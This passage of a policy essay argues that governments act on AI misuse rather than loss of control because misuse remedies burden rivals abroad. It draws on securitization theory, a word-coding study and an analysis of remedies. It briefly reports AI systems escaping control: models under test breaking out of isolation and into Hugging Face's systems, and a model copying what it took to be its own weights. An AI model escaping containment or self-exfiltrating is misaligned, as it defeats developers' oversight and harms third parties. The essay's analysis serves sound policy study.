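# Why misuse framing of AI risk fits national rivalry and loss-of-control framing does not

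## Misuse, loss of control and the question of who is to blame

Misuse and loss of control are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do very serious harm. Misuse occurs when people, such as terrorists, criminals or hostile states, deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting against its developers' and operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Governments have acted more readily on misuse. One political explanation is that a government can fight misuse by acting against an enemy, whereas guarding against loss of control mostly means restraining its own companies.

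The argument is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments used the word "frontier" in the Bletchley Declaration, from a 2023 summit in Britain, to describe where particular safety risks arise. The summit also led to a regular scientific assessment. Its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report.

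### What the two terms cover

Juelich reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that Boko Haram, the jihadist group from north-eastern Nigeria, has built AI into its fighting and its daily work. This is a clear case of misuse, because people used the software to pursue their own purpose. Bengio and colleagues list fraud, blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons under "malicious use". In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that the risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI as a credible concern.

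The obvious example of loss of control is from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The intrusion in that case did a familiar kind of damage, and it would have been misuse if a criminal gang had told the models to break in. "Misuse" and "loss of control" therefore distinguish harms by who decided on the harmful act rather than by type, such as cyber or biological. This is why choosing between the terms so quickly becomes a choice about whom to blame.

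Experts do not agree on how bad things must get before "loss of control" is the right name. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for situations in which nobody controls the system and getting control back is impossible or extremely costly. Some researchers think such a situation could end in human extinction, and others find the whole idea implausible. By that standard the July incident does not qualify, since OpenAI did regain control. Other definitions are looser. When Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, compared them, they found that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not treat the loss as necessarily permanent, and that an American bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal extends to systems that merely break their operators' rules. They proposed three grades instead:

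- deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as can be, with extinction as the example

The broad sense of loss of control is more useful for policy. Lawmakers are writing rules about the milder grades, and a government that waited for the strict grade would be too late to decide anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also takes the broad view. It matches the July incident to a list of warning signs for loss of control, including an AI agent acquiring resources it had no authority to use.

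### How a frame assigns blame

Framing means presenting a problem so that one cause, one culprit and one kind of remedy stand out. The standard account is *Framing* (1993), in which the communication scholar Robert Entman reduced it to selection and salience. A speaker selects some parts of a situation and makes them more noticeable, which gives the audience a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists presented a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. Readers who accepted this account of the war needed little further argument to favour American support.

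A frame can change people's choices without a single false statement. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. When the experimenters described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22 percent chose it. The participants were answering a questionnaire, not making government policy, and Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee any effect on its readers.

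Blame is the most important part of the frame for AI. The political scientist Deborah Stone divided the causes people give for public problems into four kinds: intentional, accidental, mechanical and inadvertent. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* contrasts intention, where a person or group knowingly caused the harm, with accident, where fate or luck caused it and nobody is at fault. An inadvertent cause lies between the two, since people acted on purpose but the harm was an unintended side effect.

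Misuse is a story about a villain who intends harm. Loss of control is closest to a story of inadvertent harm, in which a developer deliberately builds a system, for profit or for research, and the system then does something the developer never wanted. The culprit is a company with respectable aims, probably a large employer and taxpayer, and perhaps also a government that let it go ahead. The company would prefer to call the event an accident, and its critics would call it negligence. People can also blame the machine, as in the headline of a news account by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

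### Three dangers under two names

The two categories of misuse and loss of control are too few. In July 2026, security experts told the US Congress about a new generation of threats, with China foremost among them and AI accelerating them. IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* (2026) placed their testimony in the context of the approaching 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Terrorism and great-power rivalry thus appear together, as if they were one problem.

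*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a clearer division between rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of Scale AI. The table adds a variant they also discuss, in which a rival state loses control of its own AI system.

| Danger | Who is to blame | Whom it threatens | Is it a matter of rivalry? |
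|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals use AI | The attackers | Every state | No |
| A rival state uses AI as a weapon | The rival's government | The states it opposes | Yes |
| A country's own AI system escapes control | Its own developers | That country, and possibly all others | No |
| A rival's AI system escapes control | The rival's developers and government | All states, the rival included | The danger is shared, but the blame falls abroad |

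An engineered pathogen would not stop at a border, and neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if terrorists released one. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that every nation has an interest in keeping AI capabilities from terrorists, and they borrow their methods from the control of nuclear and chemical materials. In July 2026, scientists from 13 countries, including the United States and China, called managing the misuse of downloadable models "a shared international interest" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In *Trump-Xi Summit*, published that September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, urged Presidents Trump and Xi to start working together on AI and biological weapons.

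A rival state's AI weapons are different because one side's gain is the other side's loss. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that disables a country's critical infrastructure or finds the submarines on which its nuclear deterrent depends. "Misuse" is an odd word for this, because the state that builds such a weapon will call it defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* classes this danger as strategic competition and advises states, among other things, to adopt AI weapons of their own, whereas nobody would suggest that governments respond to bioterrorism by practising it themselves.

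So "misuse" covers both terrorists and rival states, but only misuse by a rival state is a matter of national rivalry. The two groups are sometimes hard to separate. Hackers who work with a government's approval could belong to either, and Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors. A workable test is whether all the great powers would want the attacker stopped.

Even careful writers group misuse by armed groups with misuse by rival states. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for American policymakers, advises them to ask anyone with a proposal who or what the relevant actor is, and whether the worry is accident, adversarial misuse or losing control of autonomous systems. Those are good questions, but "adversarial misuse" is a single item on the list, and an official could choose it with either Boko Haram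 or the Chinese army in mind.

The last row of the table separates a foreign culprit from a hostile intention, which usually go together. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state loses control of its AI while hurrying to get ahead, it endangers all the others. That state meant no harm, but the other governments would still see a foreigner as at fault. Whether a government blames its own companies for loss of control therefore depends on whose system it imagines escaping.

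### Chips and weights

Whichever danger a government has in mind, its remedies need something to act on, and in practice that is mostly chips and model weights.

AI chips are specialised processors that carry out the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the International AI Safety Report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and computing power is one of the main inputs. Because chips are physical objects, a state can count them, track shipments and refuse to sell them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium. Taiwan is central to their production, so the supply is easier to monitor but more vulnerable to being cut off.

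A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until it performs well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so a thief who copies them gets the capability without paying for the training, though he still needs chips to run it. Weights also matter for loss of control, because a system that could copy its own weights to other computers would be hard to switch off. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied files that researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights.

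Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models benefit researchers as well as companies that could not afford to train their own. But the developer cannot recall them, users can strip out the safeguards fairly easily, and nobody monitors what people do with them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, a freely downloadable model will be able to do anything for an attacker within about a year that a closely guarded model can do today.

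### The claim as a chain

The political explanation has four links.

1. A frame places the threat somewhere. Misuse places it with an enemy, often abroad. Loss of control, in its usual form, places it with developers at home.
2. The place suggests the remedy. Against an enemy, a government denies him the means, for instance through export controls on chips, and builds better defences than his. Against an accident at home, it limits what its own companies and agencies may build or use.
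3. Each remedy has a cost, and somebody bears it. Denial is meant to hurt the rival. Limits at home fall on domestic companies and may shrink the country's lead, that is, how far its AI capability is ahead of its rival's.
4. Governments choose the remedies whose costs fall on others, and so they act on misuse and put off loss of control.

A foreign culprit may also help at the first link, because an issue is easier to present as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures (political scientists call this securitization) when there is somebody to defend against. The later links appear in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create an almost irresistible case against regulation. A choice among several reasonable policies becomes a yes-or-no question of national survival. The large AI companies have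 adopted this language too. When the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and said that policy would decide the outcome.

Misuse framing fits national rivalry best when the feared misuse is by a rival state. The fit is less certain when the feared misuse is by terrorists, because a government may respond by pursuing chip smugglers or by requiring its own developers to build in safeguards, and these responses impose very different burdens at home.

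The convenience explanation is that governments favour the misuse framing because its remedies suit national rivalry, whatever they believe about the risks. The main alternative, the belief explanation, is that they think misuse is more likely, nearer or better proven than loss of control. Governments could reasonably think this, given how much experts disagree about loss of control.

The convenience explanation does not require bad faith. Entman observed that people make framing judgements unconsciously as well as consciously, guided by ideas they already hold. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American political elites publicly debated whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Many of them presumably meant what they said, but by tacit consensus they left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and critics who raised it had little chance of influencing policy.

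The causal chain can also work by selection. Suppose half the officials in a ministry sincerely fear terrorists with AI, and the other half sincerely fear that a domestic laboratory will lose control of a model. Both groups submit proposals. Those that burden foreigners meet little resistance, while the finance ministry, industry lobbyists and generals worried about losing the country's lead oppose those that burden domestic companies. After a few years, far more laws address misuse than loss of control, although no official has misrepresented their views. Proof that a minister sincerely fears terrorists more than loss of control would therefore not disprove the causal chain.

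## Threats with an adversary and threats without one

A country that suffers harm from abroad reacts differently depending on whether somebody meant it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum essay about the politics of AI, gives an example. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the air pollution kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. If A instead fired a missile that killed five people in B, B might well bomb the launch site, even though the missile killed fewer people.

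Securitization theory tries to explain this difference. It applies to the first step of the political explanation, in which a frame locates the threat either in an enemy or in developers at home, and it suggests why it is hard to get loss of control treated as an emergency. There is also some evidence about how American officials and scientists talk about AI, but it is weaker than its precise figures suggest.

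### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, a politician performs an act by calling something a security issue. E-International Relations, an academic website, quotes their comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship, which people also do by saying the words.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists five components of securitization, and the American response to the September 11 attacks had all of them. A speaker with authority (President George W. Bush) identifies something that needs protection (the United States) and a threat to its survival (jihadist terrorism). If an audience (Congress and the public) accepts the argument, the government can take exceptional measures that normal politics would rule out,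 such as detention without trial. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has made only what the theory calls a securitizing move, and normal politics continues.

The threat may be less grave than the speaker claims. American leaders thought communism in Vietnam was dangerous enough to go to war over, but Vietnam turned communist and the United States still won the Cold War. Similar dangers can also get different treatment. *Against Aschenbrenner* notes that white nationalist terrorism in the United States never provoked the surveillance that Islamic terrorism did.

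This makes the theory useful for comparing misuse with loss of control, because it can describe how an audience came to accept one danger and not the other, though not whether the audience was right. A government that ignores loss of control looks much the same in this theory whether it finds the evidence weak or the remedy inconvenient, so securitization alone cannot show whether belief or convenience explains the government's choice.

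Scholars also disagree about how much effect the word "security" has by itself. Some think it is powerful whoever uses it, and others think its effect depends on having the right speaker and the right audience. The case of AI seems to support the second view, since prominent scientists have warned of human extinction for years without prompting anything like wartime measures.

### Threats and risks

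Security language does not always involve an enemy. In 2012, the political scientist Olaf Corry proposed that officials can treat an issue as a risk instead of a threat, which he called "riskification". *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) explains that a threat looms and implies a direct chain of causes leading to harm. A risk is a set of conditions that make some future harm possible, and it may be uncertain and distant. The concept of risk comes from insurance and the private sector, whereas security traditionally belongs to the state.

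Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add ordinary politics as a third possibility, using a scheme that Mark Rhinard and colleagues developed for climate policy.

| | Threat-based language | Risk-based language | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something the government can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goals |
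| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

A warning that China will steal American models and use them in a war describes a threat with an adversary. Loss of control usually sounds like a threat without one, because no one wants it to happen and the harm depends on things like hurried testing. An example is the warning that developers do not understand their models well enough to put them in charge of a power grid.

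Misuse and loss of control can each be described with or without an adversary. An official can present AI-assisted bioterrorism as an attack by a particular group, or as a risk that comes from loose controls on laboratories and models. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, people who want governments to protect humanity from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often present the machine itself as the enemy. But their own country may be building that machine, and to fight it, a government would still have to tell its own companies to stop or slow down.

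The lack of an enemy matters more when the remedy is stronger. It is a small handicap for people who want AI companies to report their test results and a much larger one for people who want the government to halt development. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines strictly without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare those industries with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results. They think a government could impose such rules through normal politics, but they doubt that it could register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability without securitizing AI first.

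Risk-based language also has critics. If danger lies in general conditions and not in a particular enemy, the government has no obvious point at which to stop taking precautions. Hobson and Corry worry that this spreads security measures further than anyone intended. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.

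### Why states rarely unite to protect humanity

Loss of control could in principle become a security issue for everyone at once. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on security talk in China, includes the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons and climate change among its examples. Each side in the Cold War claimed to be defending something bigger than a country, such as the free world or socialism, but each also had an enemy, which climate change lacks.

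Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that most security politics happens between states and similar groups because these groups can easily present each other as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world struggles to find an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells connect this to identity. A nation faces a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of belonging, and this may be why loyalty to nations lasts longer than loyalty to humanity. Humanity has no outsiders, unless AI systems count, and no government that could speak or act for it.

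The fullest study of the problem is Nathan Sears's University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), which examines why states do not mobilise against dangers that could destroy civilisation. In the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the great powers are drawn to two competing accounts of security, one about protecting humanity and the other about protecting the nation. When the national account wins, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and the attempt to protect humanity fails.

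Sears examined three histories in detail: the proposals for international control of atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. He proposed three conditions that decide which account of security prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how strong the domestic groups pushing each account are, and what they stand to gain
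- what political leaders believe about the threats

The last condition means that Sears did not explain everything by rivalry. A leader who doubts that a technology could destroy humanity will also favour the nation, which is the belief explanation. Rivalry and domestic interests are closer to the convenience explanation.

Sears also compared a wider set of ten cases. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of them as successes or partial successes: the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and biological weapons. The other six are international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. The great powers agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons, but not that they should give up their own, as one would expect if governments prefer remedies that burden other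 countries.

Rivalry can defeat an idea that has serious supporters, as the case of atomic energy shows. After 1945, leading scientists and a fair number of politicians wanted international control, and an American proposal called the Baruch Plan went to negotiation. But the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not promise to forgo one until the Americans gave up theirs.

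Sears's results warrant caution because they rest on only ten cases, and scholars disagree about how to score them. Haydn Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also thinks Sears could have included anti-ballistic missile control as a case of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find no success for nuclear weapons or climate change. Circular reasoning is also a risk. If a historian decides which account of security prevailed by looking at what the great powers eventually did, the theory will fit every case.

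Even in the nuclear case, rivalry was not the only obstacle. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, re-examines the history of the bomb. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at the time about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence. President Truman was only half persuaded by the calls for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily get rid of it.

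The same summary describes surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. The main reasons seem to have been that it felt distant and that they could do nothing about it. Nuclear war has an obvious enemy, so the lack of an enemy cannot be the whole reason people put off thinking about catastrophe. People may neglect loss of control partly because it also feels distant and beyond their influence.

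Success might not be entirely welcome either. Hobson and Corry note that somebody must decide what "humanity" needs, and fear that powerful states would pass off their own interests as everyone's. They trace modern security institutions to about 1940, when the language of "national security" began to replace that of ministries of war, and doubt that such institutions stop dividing the world into us and them when they start to speak for the planet.

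### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these kinds of language in American discussion of AI, using 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and two news organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used software to label passages in each text with codes. They based their first codes on securitization theory and added more after an initial reading, for a total of 30. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

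The most frequent codes were "security", with 1,367 uses, and "risk", with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575 and "regulation" 457. The most interesting result is that very different words accompany "militarization" and "regulation".

| Code | Times it appears with "militarization" | Times it appears with "regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 18 | 1 |
| Threat | 11 | 7 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 3 |
| Harm | 2 | 9 |
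| Danger | 2 | 8 |
| Risk | 27 | 66 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 19 |

In these texts, "adversary" often appears near military topics and hardly ever near regulation, while "catastrophic" shows the reverse pattern. This is roughly what the political explanation predicts. "Terrorism" appears in three passages on each side, which would fit the idea that terrorists are a different case from rival states, but six passages are too few to rely on. Even the larger numbers are modest, with "adversary" appearing in only about 3 percent of the passages on militarization.

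The table also combines officials, scientists and journalists, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not find the scientists' "catastrophic" tone in the government documents. So the 19 passages that link catastrophe with regulation probably come more from scientists asking for regulation than from governments offering it. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries, refer to humanity and to states in the plural, and call for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based, although it names no enemy. Not every expert wrote this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), for example, presents China as the main danger.

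The clearest comparison of government language is between Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission. "Militarization" accounts for 10.67 percent of the codes in the commission's report and 1.60 percent of those in the order. "Regulation" accounts for 3.34 percent of the codes in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The report also refers to China 696 times.

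It seems likely that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the commission's *Final report* (2021) but cited its *Interim report* (2019) by mistake. The interim report has 96 pages, and references take up part or all of the last 27. To mention China 696 times, it would need about ten mentions on every page of the main text and appendices. The final report has more than 750 pages, so the same count would come to slightly less than one mention per page. Inside Defense, a trade news service, also described the final report as covering most of its subject "through the lens of competition with China".

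The broad contrast with the executive order probably still holds, because the interim report also ties AI closely to competition with China. The mistake would matter more for their cautious suggestion that threat-based language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk-based language under Biden's. The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021, less than six weeks after Biden took office. Most of the work must have been done earlier, but the commission was independent of both presidents, so its report is poor evidence about either. The report is also long enough that it could account for a large share of the raw counts in the table.

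The comparison cannot separate the effect of the president from the effect of each document's purpose. Congress asked a security commission about national security, and the commission wrote about rivals and armed forces, while the White House wrote rules for companies and agencies and used the word "risk". A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security scored far higher than the commission on "militarization", at 43.7 percent, and the obvious reason is its subject. The emphasis also varies between Trump's own orders. His 2019 order has a section on protecting America's advantage in AI, while his 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI mostly treats security as a matter of indirect consequences. Testing whether the president makes a difference would require comparing documents by the same agency on the same subject under each president.

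The figures also do not show how officials talk about loss of control. "Control" is the third most common code, with 659 uses, and it appears with "catastrophic" 41 times, more than any other code in the published comparison. These counts do not establish concern about runaway AI, because officials also write about export controls, arms control and access controls, and a single code for "control" does not distinguish these from a developer losing control of a model.

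The executive order lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among its most pressing security risks, and people worry a great deal about deliberate attacks in these areas. The White House could therefore discuss misuse in the language of precaution, which complicates any pairing of misuse with "threats" and loss of control with "risks". The choice of language depends at least partly on whether the speaker has a particular enemy in mind.

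What a government writes can also differ from what it does. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, a year before it issued an order full of the language of risk, and counting words in the order would not reveal those restrictions. Two researchers picked the 25 texts by hand, with some care to include conflicting views. Such a sample can show that both ways of talking exist in Washington, but not which one drives policy.

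### When national security protects other countries

Sears thought that national security usually conflicts with humanity's security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic. If the American government feared that terrorists would use AI to design a biological weapon and attack the United States, it might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on people who order dangerous DNA sequences. It would be acting only to protect the United States, but because an engineered disease spreads, these measures would make other countries safer too.

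This can work even when the motive is rivalry. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see a precedent in biological weapons. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only after they had begun to disarm for their own reasons. This is a more encouraging reading of one of the successes Sears lists, although Belfield's point about Soviet cheating applies to it too.

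They accept that national security concerns can also lead states to militarise AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and in an extreme case to attack a rival's data centres before the rival gets too far ahead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In their view, what a government thinks the danger is matters more than whether it sets out to protect the nation or humanity. Its precautions may help everyone if it mainly fears the technology's effects, but probably will not if it mainly fears losing to a rival.

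*Against Aschenbrenner* agrees that better security for model weights is useful, but argues that governments could require it through normal politics, without the secrecy and urge for supremacy that come with a national emergency. Once officials believe that survival depends on being ahead, they may keep racing even with no serious competitor. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed.

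Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include loss of control among the dangers that affect individual states as well as humanity. Even a government that cares only about its own country therefore has reason to take it seriously, since an AI system that escapes from an American laboratory may well do its first damage in America. But this selfish reason for precaution competes with the selfish wish to stay ahead.

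## What each remedy does to a country's lead

A government that slows down its own AI companies may make its country safer but let a rival catch up. Export controls and better defences seem to avoid this trade-off, because they can reduce a danger while protecting the lead. But each remedy works through several steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### Export controls

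Export controls are meant to widen a country's lead by limiting a rival's computing power, or "compute". A rival that cannot buy the best chips trains fewer and smaller models, so its AI improves more slowly.

The controls seem to reduce the rival's compute, provided the government enforces them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, uses projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026, made by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. If nobody smuggled chips, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at its usual rate would cut the ratio to 10, and direct sales of advanced chips to China would cut it to about 2.

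It is less clear that having less compute gives a country worse models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that national totals matter less than how many chips one developer can bring together. On its evidence, China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and a shortage would then matter more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the United States at 77 percent of computing capacity and China at 12 percent, but argues that the shortage mostly limits how widely China can deploy AI. So the controls may do more to hold back a rival's economy and armed forces than its best model.

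The rival may also adapt. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that denying China chips pushed it to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures show that the models are popular, but not that the chip controls are the reason. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that the controls had this effect: researchers in both countries were already working as hard as they could on efficiency, and Chinese models get no more out of each chip than American ones do.

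Chip controls are much better suited to the danger from a rival state than to the danger from terrorists. A terrorist group will download an open-weight model or misuse a commercial service rather than train a frontier model, so it does not need thousands of chips. The controls affect terrorists only indirectly, by weakening the Chinese models they might download. If the Lawfare article is right, the controls could instead help terrorists, because they would have made more capable models available to everyone.

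Export controls also cost the country that imposes them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, expected new restrictions in 2025 to cost it $8 billion of sales in a single quarter, according to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The company has lobbied hard to sell more to China. A government that keeps the controls anyway accepts a large loss at home to protect its lead, which is a little different from choosing remedies that only foreigners pay for.

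### Finding and fixing weaknesses first

A country gains a defensive advantage by having stronger models before attackers do. Suppose its developers build a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and they first give it to the people who maintain the software, who use it to find and fix flaws. When a criminal gang or hostile state gets an equally good model some months later, fewer flaws remain to exploit.

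This only works if the lead lasts longer than the repairs take. If the lead is three months, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software is exposed for nine months. A government worried about misuse therefore has a reason to want faster AI development at home. It could also gain time without speeding up development, by having developers delay general release while defenders make repairs, or by protecting model weights from theft.

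A country could have an advantage in numbers as well as in time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by the research organisation Forethought) puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, and so use several AI defenders against each AI attacker. This assumes the defenders are in the right places, but an attacker chooses the target and may need only one way in. More software agents would also do little for a city where terrorists had already released a pathogen.

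People can either repair or exploit the flaws a model finds. A rival that sees the United States building models that find flaws cannot easily tell which use the United States intends, and may hurry to build its own.

### Restraint

Under restraint, developers train or release their next model later, which gives safety researchers time to study existing models and legislators time to write rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But unless the rival has agreed to stop, it keeps developing AI in the meantime, and the country's lead shrinks. Restraint in one country also does nothing to prevent the rival's own system from escaping control.

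Mild restraint may barely reduce a country's lead, but it also gains little time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) while other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that is probably a slight underestimate.

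Waiting periods look more useful. They require a developer to wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days. If it kept to this throughout, Lifland expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that restrictions mild enough to preserve the lead will delay AI by far less than Amodei's year or two.

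### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

value of a measure = p × D × e − c + w × g

Here p is the probability of the harm, D is how bad the harm would be, and e is the share of the risk that the measure removes. The direct cost of the measure is c. The change in the country's lead is g, which is negative if the lead shrinks, and w is the weight the government puts on the lead, which is 1 throughout the table.

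| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against misuse | 0.02 × 100 × 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slowing down alone | 0.04 × 200 × 0.1 − 0.5 − 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Slowing down together with the rival | 0.04 × 200 × 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 | 2.7 |
| The same joint slowdown, for a government that doubts the risk | 0.001 × 200 × 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 | −0.42 |

The government in the first three rows thinks loss of control is twice as likely as serious misuse, and twice as bad. It still chooses the misuse defence over slowing down alone, because it would lose its lead by slowing down. If w were 0, slowing down alone would have a value of 0.3 instead of −0.7. A government can therefore make these two decisions even if it takes loss of control seriously.

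If neither side gains on the other in a joint slowdown, g is 0, and the weight the government puts on its lead no longer affects its decision. A government that fears loss of control then has a good reason to accept, while one that puts the probability at 0.001 still refuses. Willingness to accept a joint slowdown is therefore a way to distinguish the convenience explanation from plain disbelief. If rivalry was the obstacle, removing it should change the government's decision.

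The contrast holds across a range of probabilities. With the other numbers unchanged, slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the probability of loss of control is above 7.5 percent, but slowing down together is worthwhile if it is above about 0.6 percent. Governments with estimates between those figures would refuse to slow down alone but agree to slow down together.

A government under heavy pressure from its own AI industry might refuse a joint slowdown even if it believed in the danger, because the direct cost c remains when the rival slows down too. In this example, c would have to exceed 3.2 for that to happen, more than six times the figure in the table. Also, g is a change from what a country would otherwise expect, so a joint slowdown is a loss for a country that was about to pull further ahead or catch up.

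### A published model of the race

The formula treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each side reacts to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this interaction.

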